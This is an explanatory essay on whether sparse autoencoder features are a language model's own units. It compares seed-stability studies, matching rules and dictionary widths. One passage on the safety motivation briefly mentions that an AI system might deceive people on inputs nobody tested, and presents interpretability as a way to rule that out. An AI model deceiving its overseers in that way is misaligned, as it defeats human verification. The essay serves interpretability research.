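# Are sparse autoencoder features the model's own units? Evidence from random seeds, dictionary widths and meta-decomposition

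## What a sparse autoencoder latent is, and what would make it canonical

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few vectors from a list of many thousands. The vectors often line up with things a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal citations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a human can follow, therefore often describe them as the features the model itself uses. Whether they are right depends on how the list is produced and what would make a list the model's own.

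### Why single neurons fail as units

Neurons are the obvious candidates for the parts of a neural network. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), every neuron in a layer outputs a number, and these numbers together form the layer's activation vector. In language models, a neuron rarely stands for just one property of the text, so the vector is hard to read one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit monosemantic if it fires on one coherent thing.

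The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so each feature lies along its own mixture of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own axis and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with one another, but this seldom happens if they seldom occur together. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions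 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Sparsity also makes it possible, in principle, to recover the packed features. A long list of feature values cannot in general be recovered from a short activation vector, but if only a few of the values are nonzero, the problem often has one solution. Recovering sparse values in this way is called compressed sensing.

### How the autoencoder replaces neurons

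An SAE tries to do this unpacking. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}$$

Here $W^{enc}$ and $W^{dec}$ are weight matrices, $b^{enc}$ and $b^{dec}$ are constant offsets, $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and $m$ is the SAE's width. Each of the $m$ entries of $f(x)$, together with its encoder and decoder vectors, is a latent. Column $i$ of $W^{dec}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation $f_i(x)$. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary.

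Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write in a form that covers the common designs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(f(x)) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes the use of many latents at once, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily, and the third is an auxiliary term that only some designs need. Nothing in the loss rewards a latent for meaning something, or for mattering to what the language model does next. Four designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

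- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the design that Bricken and colleagues used. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the penalty is the sum of the activations, so training pushes all of them downwards, including those that a good reconstruction needs at full size. Each decoder vector must also keep length one, since otherwise smaller activations and longer decoder vectors would lower the penalty and leave the output unchanged.
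- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, but it allots the same number of latents to every input, simple or complicated. The auxiliary term trains latents that have stopped firing ("dead" latents) to predict whatever error remains.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of inputs together, so that one input can use more latents than another. After training, a single threshold that researchers estimate from the training data takes over.
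- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold of its own, which training adjusts. Activations above it pass unchanged and the rest become zero. The penalty counts active latents directly, and because a count has no useful gradient, training relies on an approximate one. Researchers cannot fix the sparsity in advance and have to search for the value of $\lambda$ that produces it.

Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because SAEs scale to very large datasets and partly out of concern that a stronger method might recover features the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder does roughly what one layer of the language model can do, so the model should also be able to extract whatever features the encoder finds.

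*Towards Monosemanticity* trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. One of the latents fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is high. No single neuron responds to the same text. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent fires on a mixture of non-English languages.

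### Three numbers that describe an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. In a TopK SAE it is simply $k$. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. Researchers read the two together, since an SAE can always buy a better reconstruction with more active latents. A wider dictionary buys one too. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. At width 768, L0 was 35.2 and the mean squared error 2.72. At width 98,304, L0 had risen only to 43.9 while the error had fallen to 1.14.

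Neither number measures whether the latents mean anything. For that, researchers use automated interpretation. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes an explanation. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, uses the explanation to predict where the latent fires in new text, and the score measures how well those predictions match the recorded activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each explanation on 100 sequences that activated the latent and 100 that did not. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, the average score was 0.72 out of 1, with a quarter of the explanations below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Random guessing would be right about half the time on such a test, so the typical explanation is informative but leaves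 a good deal unpredicted.

The score also depends on how researchers choose the new text. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, and on only about one token in ten thousand. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so the judge can call every passage inactive and be right each time, even if the explanation covers only Socrates. Splitting the sample evenly between active and inactive text, as Paulo and Belrose did, fixes this problem, but an overly broad explanation can still score well. If the inactive passages come from unrelated material, "legal text" may score nearly as well as the exact phrase on which the latent fires.

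Averaging over a dictionary also introduces distortion, because the usual average weights every latent equally while activation is concentrated in a few. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. They found that the latents with the largest shares were also harder to interpret than the rest, so a good average can hide poor explanations of the latents that contribute most.

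### Why "latent" and "feature" are different words

A latent is part of the SAE. A feature, in the sense used here, is a property that the language model itself represents, whether or not anyone trains an SAE on it. Leask and colleagues make this distinction in their glossary, but much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that latents are the model's own units when that is the question in dispute. If someone trains ten SAEs on the same frozen language model with different widths, sparsity levels or random starting weights, the latents will differ even though the model has not changed.

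That alone does not show that the latents are unreal, since each SAE might capture a different part of one long list of features. But there are other reasons to distinguish latents from features. An SAE is trained only on activations, and Bricken and colleagues point out that its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the model's computation. They tested this for the Arabic latent by setting its activation to zero and running the rest of the model, which made predictions of Arabic tokens worse. A latent that passes such a test has a causal role, which an explanation score cannot establish, but it may still be one of several workable ways to divide up the same activity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, argues that if two features always occur together in the activation data, no training objective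 based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them, because a single latent covering both would reconstruct the data just as well.

"Feature" is the harder of the two words to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network might learn but people have not discovered. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in any deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

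### The hope for a complete list

Between 2022 and 2024, many researchers hoped that SAE latents would turn out to be the model's own features. Before SAEs were widely used, Elhage and colleagues set the goal of finding a method to "identify and enumerate over all features" in a model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues reasoned that if superposition requires sparse features, searching for directions whose sparse sums reconstruct every activation might recover the network's own features. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because it would probably have fewer "true features", so a dictionary of practical size might cover them all. By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were among the strongest language models of the time.

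Interest in a complete list of features came from safety concerns. Ordinary testing shows how a model behaves only on the inputs somebody tried, but an AI system might deceive people on inputs nobody tried. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wanted to support claims such as "a model will never lie", and saw a possible route through a complete set of features. An investigator could check how each feature on this finite list connects to the others and conclude that no mechanism for a certain behaviour exists anywhere in the network, so no input could produce it. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative. Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out one obstacle, which is that researchers who look for features after training don't know how many there are to find.

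Some researchers still defend this hope. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such features exist and that larger SAEs recover more of them.

### What "canonical" requires, and how to test it

Paulo and Belrose observed that these hopes seem to require a unique, objective way to decompose the network. Leask and colleagues made this requirement precise by calling a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no variant sets), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

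The safety argument needs all of this. If the list is incomplete, it may lack the dangerous feature. If a second training run produces a different list that is equally good by every measure, the investigator has no basis for choosing which list to use when claiming that "no such mechanism exists". And if an entry combines several features, the model may use one of them in a way that inspecting the whole entry would miss.

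A dictionary can be useful while falling well short of this. Zhang and Wang propose a different standard, by which a good dictionary has no duplicate or dead latents, covers the concepts of interest, gives each latent one concept and activates few latents per input. They judge a dictionary against a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail. If it has too few latents for that set, some concepts go missing or share a latent, and if it has too many, some latents are dead or duplicate others. By this standard, a coarse dictionary and a fine one could both be good for different purposes, but at most one of them could be the canonical set of units.

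Each of the three properties has its own test. To test completeness, Leask and colleagues insert a latent from a wider dictionary into a narrower one and see whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the narrower dictionary was missing something. This test can show that a dictionary is incomplete, but it can't show that the widest one is complete, because a still wider SAE might add something. Comparing widths also bears on uniqueness, because a broad latent in a small dictionary is often replaced by several specific ones in a larger dictionary.

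To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues train a second SAE, the meta-SAE, to reconstruct the first SAE's decoder directions from a much smaller dictionary. A latent whose direction is reconstructed as a sum of a few meaningful parts looks like a compound. But this decomposes the SAE's vectors, so it doesn't by itself show that the model handles the parts separately.

Comparing seeds tests whether an SAE's dictionary is unique. A seed is the number that fixes an SAE's random starting weights, and Paulo and Belrose varied it while holding the language model, the training text and the order of the text constant. Any difference between the resulting dictionaries therefore comes from the starting point, and they found that the dictionaries agreed only in part. This means that training doesn't always produce the model's own list of units, but a unique list that training fails to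 find could still exist. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because two runs of one method share that method's biases. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that highly consistent dictionaries can still yield plausible but unfaithful explanations. They still put stability between runs first because, they argue, the search for canonical units presupposes some of it before questions of atomicity or completeness arise. Measuring stability requires a rule for when two latents from different runs count as the same one, because latents come in no fixed order.

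## How two dictionaries are compared

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary because the decoder only adds up their contributions. Paulo and Belrose imagine shuffling all the latents in an SAE, moving each one's encoder vector, offset and decoder vector together. The shuffled copy gives the same reconstruction of every input with the same number of active latents, but comparing latent 1 with latent 1, latent 2 with latent 2 and so on would show almost nothing in common. Two SAEs trained from different seeds have the same problem even if they learn identical latents, because the random starting weights determine where each latent ends up.

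The order and length of decoder vectors are arbitrary, so Song and colleagues call two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ equivalent if $A' = APD$, where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. Researchers compare vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

A latent's index is meaningful when two SAEs start from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose think another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of those models probably depends on this shared seed.

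### Best cosine and one-to-one matching

Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the decoder directions of two dictionaries, A and B. The simplest rule gives each latent in A its nearest neighbour in B:

$$s_i = \max_{j}\ \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

The rule matches each latent $i$ in dictionary A to the latent in dictionary B with the highest cosine similarity, $s_i$. The average of $s_i$ over A is the mean maximum cosine similarity. The rule takes little compute, but several latents in A may match the same latent in B. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used this rule to compare seeds on GPT-2 Small.

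One-to-one matching forbids this. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ of B that makes the total similarity as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best reordering without trying every one. Its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary width. Matching two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took Song and colleagues a few hours on a multi-core processor.

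A small example shows how the two rules can disagree. Take two dictionaries of three latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A latent counts as shared if its cosine with its partner is at least 0.7, and as an orphan otherwise. If each latent's partner is the one in the other dictionary with the highest cosine, A1 and A2 both match B1, at 0.90 and 0.85, and A3 matches B3 at 0.40, so two of the three latents in A are shared. In the other direction, B1 matches A1 at 0.90, but neither B2 nor B3 has a cosine above 0.40 with any latent in A, so only one of the three latents in B is shared.

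In one-to-one matching, pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total similarity of 1.60. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead gives 1.65, the highest total of the six possible pairings. The Hungarian algorithm therefore chooses the second pairing, which separates the closest pair in the table and matches A1 with B2 at 0.40, so only one latent counts as shared.

The right count depends on the question. Best cosine tests whether any latent in B is close to A1, and one is. One-to-one matching tests whether B has a separate latent for each latent in A, and B has only one for A1 and A2 to share.

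On real dictionaries this conflict is rare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two rules matched, where 1 would mean identical sets. Paulo and Belrose found that the proportion of shared latents barely changed when they switched rules. They report that where the best cosine was higher than the Hungarian one, the nearest neighbour already had a partner, as B1 does in the example. The choice between these two rules is therefore unlikely to explain disagreements between studies of different seeds.

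### Requiring the encoder and decoder to agree

The rules so far look only at decoder directions and ignore the encoder vector, which determines when a latent fires. Training usually starts the decoder as a copy of the encoder (transposed), but the two can drift apart. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice:

$$P_{dec} = \arg\max_P\ \mathrm{tr}(P^{\top} D_1^{\top} D_2), \qquad P_{enc} = \arg\max_P\ \mathrm{tr}(P^{\top} E_1 E_2^{\top})$$

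The columns of $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the decoder vectors of the two SAEs, and the rows of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are their encoder vectors, all scaled to length one. The product $D_1^{\top} D_2$ is a table of cosines like the one above. $P$ selects one entry in each row and column, and the trace is the sum of the selected entries.

A latent is shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. A latent that writes in the same direction as its partner but fires on different text is therefore an orphan. For two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, the cosines fell into a high group and a low group. Paulo and Belrose report an average similarity of 0.72 for latents that had the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for those that did not.

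### An average and a share answer different questions

Song and colleagues don't count shared latents. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average cosine over the best one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{m}\ \max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Taking the absolute value counts a vector and its exact opposite as the same direction. This suits classical dictionary learning, where coefficients may be negative. In the usual SAE designs, a latent's activation is never negative, so two opposite latents have opposite effects, and the measure slightly overstates how similar the dictionaries are.

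To test whether PW-MCC tracks correct recovery, Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known directions in an eight-dimensional space and gave each SAE 16 latents. During training, the agreement between runs followed the agreement with the true directions and ended at a similar value. But when the SAEs had more latents than they needed, 160 for 80 true directions, the average similarity to the true directions was 0.95 and the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. PW-MCC can therefore be low even when recovery is good. Nobody can run this check on a real language model, because its true directions are unknown.

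An average also doesn't show how the cosines are distributed. Suppose 60% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and the other 40% a cosine of 0.50. The mean is 0.78, and the share above 0.7 is 60%. If every pair had a cosine of 0.78, the mean would be the same but the share would be 100%. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, the mean would be only 0.09 lower but the share would be zero. Since the cosines on Pythia 160M fell into two groups, a mean of about 0.8 doesn't imply that the typical latent has a fairly similar partner. Most latents may recur almost exactly while many others don't recur at all.

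The share of latents that are stable depends on whether dead latents are counted. Dead latents receive little training, so there is no reason to expect them to match, and some SAEs have many of them. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69.3% of the latents were dead in one group of SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with $k = 256$. In that group, 3.4% of all latents and about 16% of the live ones were stable.

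### From pairs of runs to a probability for each latent

Comparing two runs gives one verdict per latent, which may be luck. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate how often a latent comes back. They train $N+1$ SAEs that differ only in their seed, choose one as the anchor, and count the other runs in which the anchor's latent $i$ has a close counterpart:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_{j}\ \cos\left(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

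Here $b_j^{(k)}$ is decoder direction $j$ of run $k$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. This fraction estimates the probability that the latent reappears. The rule is many-to-one and doesn't use the encoder, so it takes little enough compute to apply to many runs. The main experiment used 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, so each anchor latent could reappear in 95 others.

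They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent reappears in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most four.

The labels are less informative when there are fewer runs. Lim and colleagues use the same rule with three seeds in most of their experiments, and call a latent stable if it has a match in both of the other runs. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 would pass that test about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), but would almost never have a match in at least 91 of 95 runs.

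### What a cosine of 0.7 can and cannot establish

The 0.7 threshold has no special geometric meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from Leask and colleagues, who use a cosine threshold when they move latents between dictionaries of different widths, and Lim and colleagues took it from Gerasimov's group. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to a wide angle, about 45 degrees, and only about half of each vector's squared length lies along the other. A latent in B that points halfway between two perpendicular latents in A has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so best cosine would count both as reappearing even though B has merged them.

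Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that a stricter one lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share in every SAE design they tried, but did not change the order of the designs. Claims that one design is more reproducible than another are therefore more reliable than any particular percentage. Gerasimov and colleagues also note that the membership of the two groups, as well as their size, depends on the cut-offs.

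Latents might pass a threshold by chance, since each has many possible partners in a dictionary of thousands of directions. Lim and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to one of the two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within that dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair reached 0.7 after the rotation. This is expected, because a random direction in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m's activations typically has a highest cosine below 0.2 with 8,192 others.

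They also tried a threshold adapted to each SAE, set for each value of $k$ at the 95th percentile of the best cosines found when comparing latents with random others. At $k = 256$, this raised the share of latents that matched from 1.0–4.4% at the 0.7 threshold to 12.6–15%. The share was 65.7–83.5% for $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, so a badly placed threshold explained only a small part of the gap.

The rotation control can still miss some false matches. Two SAEs trained on the same activations both place their latents where those activations vary most, and rotating one of them removes this overlap. Without the rotation, a latent might reach a similarity of 0.7 with a mere neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked for this by testing whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. They recorded the activations of each stable latent on 1.31 million tokens of held-out text and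 correlated them with those of its best match in another run. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best match, the nearest neighbour in the latent's own dictionary, and a random latent that fired equally often. In the most crowded parts of the dictionary, where a mistaken match would be easiest, the correlation with the best match was 0.95.

This is good evidence that pairs above 0.7 are usually real counterparts. It is much weaker evidence about pairs below 0.7, because the check covered only latents already labelled stable. A latent that fires on the same text in two runs would still count as an orphan if its decoder directions were 50 degrees apart.

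Matching by activations would catch such cases, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this for a vision model, CLIP ViT-B/16. It records each latent's mean activation on 50,000 images and pairs latents from different runs whose records are most similar. This ranked several dictionary-learning methods by consistency in the same order as decoder cosines did. The agreement again supports rankings of methods, but the two procedures could produce the same ranking while pairing different latents.

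As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a randomly initialized GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds, although automated explanations of these SAEs' latents could still score well. High stability on the trained model therefore depends on the model's activations and does not come from SAE training alone.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all feed the activations to every run in the same order. Lim's group expects this to make the runs easier to match, which would make all these numbers more favourable, but they did not test a different order. They add that firing on the same tokens does not prove that two latents play the same causal role in the model. Testing that would require an intervention, such as removing each latent and comparing the effects.

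### Having the same partner is weaker than being similar

The cosine condition is the more informative of the two in Paulo and Belrose's criterion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that under ideal conditions, including a unique best dictionary and training that reaches it, the encoder and decoder matchings come to agree on every partner as the training data grows. The paper also notes that the converse fails, because with limited data both matchings can pair a feature with the same partner even when neither cosine is high. A matching ranks the available candidates, and the best of them may still be poor. In the example above, A3 is paired with B3 because their cosine of 0.40 is higher than those of A3's other options, and an encoder matching could easily produce the same pair.

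Their experiments show how large the difference can be. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, using between 5 million and 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. This varies the data rather than the seed, but the matching procedure is the one that Paulo and Belrose use. For a BatchTopK SAE:

| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Same partner, and both cosines above 0.7 |
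|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million tokens the average decoder cosine was 0.454, far higher than random directions would reach but well below 0.7. Automated explanations of three matched pairs, which Ghosh and colleagues chose from ReLU SAEs, suggest that latents matched at such a cosine can respond to different things. In the pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In the pair between 0.8 and 1.0, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

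Some of the agreement on partners may also come from shared initial weights. In two of those three pairs, including the least similar one, the latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights. If they did, a latent and its partner could remain each other's best candidates because they started out identical, and the proportion with the same partner would overstate the agreement between SAEs trained from independent seeds.

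## How many latents reappear under another seed

For their first test, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, to reconstruct the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. An MLP is the block of neurons in a layer that processes each token separately. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on, and differed only in their seeds. By the strict criterion, which requires encoder and decoder to agree, 42% of the latents were shared and 58% were orphans.

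The share was lower still, at 30%, on the largest model they tried, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B. The SAEs in that test had about 131,000 latents and were trained on an MLP. Paulo and Belrose reported both figures in a January 2025 preprint and again in the final version, which they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Nine seeds, and the latents that never come back

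With two runs, each latent can be checked against only one other SAE, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M and matched all 36 pairs. For every group of two to nine SAEs, they counted the latents in each member that had no counterpart in any other member. The average share of such latents fell slowly as the groups grew, and was still about 35% with all nine SAEs.

That is far more than the roughly 1.3% ($0.58^8$) we would expect if every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the eight other runs. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how often they reappear. If 35% never do, the rest must reappear in about two-thirds of the other runs, on average, to give the overall average of 42%.

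Paulo and Belrose also found that a power law that levels off above zero fits the decline in unmatched latents significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero. They conclude that some latents will never have a counterpart. They are extrapolating from nine seeds, so a latent that appears in one run out of fifty would look the same as one that appears only once.

### Ninety-six seeds

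Gerasimov and colleagues can separate those cases better with their 96 seeds. Their TopK SAEs had 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, and learned from 1 billion tokens of web text, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. (The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.)

The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a distribution with one large group near 100%, a smaller group near 0% and relatively few latents in between.

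The 52% is less solid than the 75% because it depends on the cut-offs for stable and unstable latents, while the 75% depends on the cosine threshold but not on those cut-offs. Between the two cut-offs lie 38% of the latents, and many of them seem to be just under the upper one. Among latents whose automated explanations scored above 0.7, 6,547 reappeared in at least 95% of runs and another 1,053 in 90% to 95%. Lowering the cut-off for stability from 95% to 90% would therefore enlarge the stable group among these latents by about a sixth.

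### Why the headline figures differ

The main results of five studies look hard to reconcile:

| Study | Language model | Latents | Training tokens | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output | 32,768 | 8 billion | Share with the same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 1 billion | Share with a match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
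| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | 500 million | Average cosine after one-to-one matching (PW-MCC) | 0.80 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, residual stream | 8,192 | 1 billion | Share with a match in both of two other runs | 64%, 56% and 3% at $k$ = 64, 128 and 256 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 16,384 or 65,536 | 5 to 50 million, against a 500-million reference | Same criterion as Paulo and Belrose | 2% to 29% |

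Much of the spread in these figures comes from differences in how the studies measure reappearance. The average reappearance probability is also the expected share of latents that match between two runs, so Paulo and Belrose's 42% is comparable to the 75% from Gerasimov's group, not the 52%. This makes the gap between the two studies wider than the headline figures suggest. Part of the gap comes from the encoder condition, which Gerasimov and colleagues leave out and which can only lower the number of matches.

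A similar conversion brings the results from Lim's group and Gerasimov's closer together. In the 96-seed experiment, 52% of latents reappear almost always. The overall mean is 0.75, so the 38% in the middle must reappear in roughly 60% of runs on average. Such latents would match in both of two other runs at least a third of the time, so around two-thirds of the dictionary would pass the three-seed test. Lim and colleagues found that 57% passed on GPT-2, at the neighbouring layer and with half as many training tokens.

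Song and colleagues present their average cosine of 0.80 as evidence against pessimism about seeds, since it shows that high consistency is attainable. But an average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of latents recur. Lim and colleagues also got an average best cosine of 0.80 with SAEs trained on the same model, Pythia 160M, and 67% of the latents in those SAEs were stable. In Song's data, 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed a threshold of 0.7.

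Even so, the difference from Paulo and Belrose is partly real. In their SAEs, the latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average cosine of only 0.72, and the rest were far less similar, so the overall average must be below 0.72. Their dictionary was twice as wide as Song and colleagues' and reconstructed an MLP's output rather than the residual stream. Training length cannot explain the lower average, because Paulo and Belrose trained for sixteen times as many tokens.

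### More active latents, less agreement

Raising $k$ lowers agreement between seeds in three of these studies, including Paulo and Belrose's on Pythia 160M. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80 in three steps. The stable share fell at each step, from 62% to 50% overall, while the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with explained variance rising from 0.862 to 0.902, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction alone favours less reproducible settings.

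The share of stable latents drops most steeply in the experiment on Pythia-70m. At 1 billion training tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. The vectors in that model have only 512 entries, so an SAE that uses 256 latents to describe one is hardly sparse. Dead latents explain only part of the drop, since few of the live ones were stable either. Lim and colleagues trained at only three values of $k$, so we can't tell whether the drop between 128 and 256 is gradual or sudden.

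Song and colleagues argue that a very small $k$ also lowers PW-MCC, because it forces the SAE to represent concepts inconsistently. They therefore expect PW-MCC to peak at some intermediate $k$ and recommend using the peak to choose $k$. The GPT-2 results do not contradict this, since the sweep started at $k = 32$ and a peak could lie below that.

### Width and layer

Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries on Pythia 160M agreed less, and they concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at three widths on three layers of each of three models, which allows a broader check. Each cell has the stable share first and the unstable share second:

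| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% / 22% | 36% / 16% | 39% / 9% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% / 8% | 44% / 7% | 43% / 5% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% / 3% | 47% / 4% | 43% / 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% / 14% | 56% / 11% | 63% / 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% / 6% | 57% / 10% | 32% / 47% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46% / 6% | 53% / 8% | 46% / 11% |
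| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 65% / 4% | 65% / 3% | 59% / 2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 56% / 1% | 55% / 1% | 48% / 2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68% / 1% | 63% / 1% | 51% / 2% |

The stable share falls from the narrowest to the widest dictionary in seven of the nine rows, though in some by only one or two percentage points. It rises at layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia. At layer 7 of GPT-2 and Gemma, the stable and unstable shares both shrink, so a larger share of latents reappears in some runs but not others. The claim of divergence therefore holds as a tendency at these widths, with clear exceptions in the early layers.

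Two entries deserve caution. At layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share jumps from 10% to 47% when the width doubles from 32,768 to 65,536, which breaks the pattern of every other row. A large number of dead latents could cause this, but these figures do not separate live latents from dead ones. For GPT-2 at layer 7 with 16,384 latents, the stable share is 45%, while Gerasimov and colleagues report 52% for the same nominal setting in their comparison of SAE designs, so differences of a few points between rows are weak evidence.

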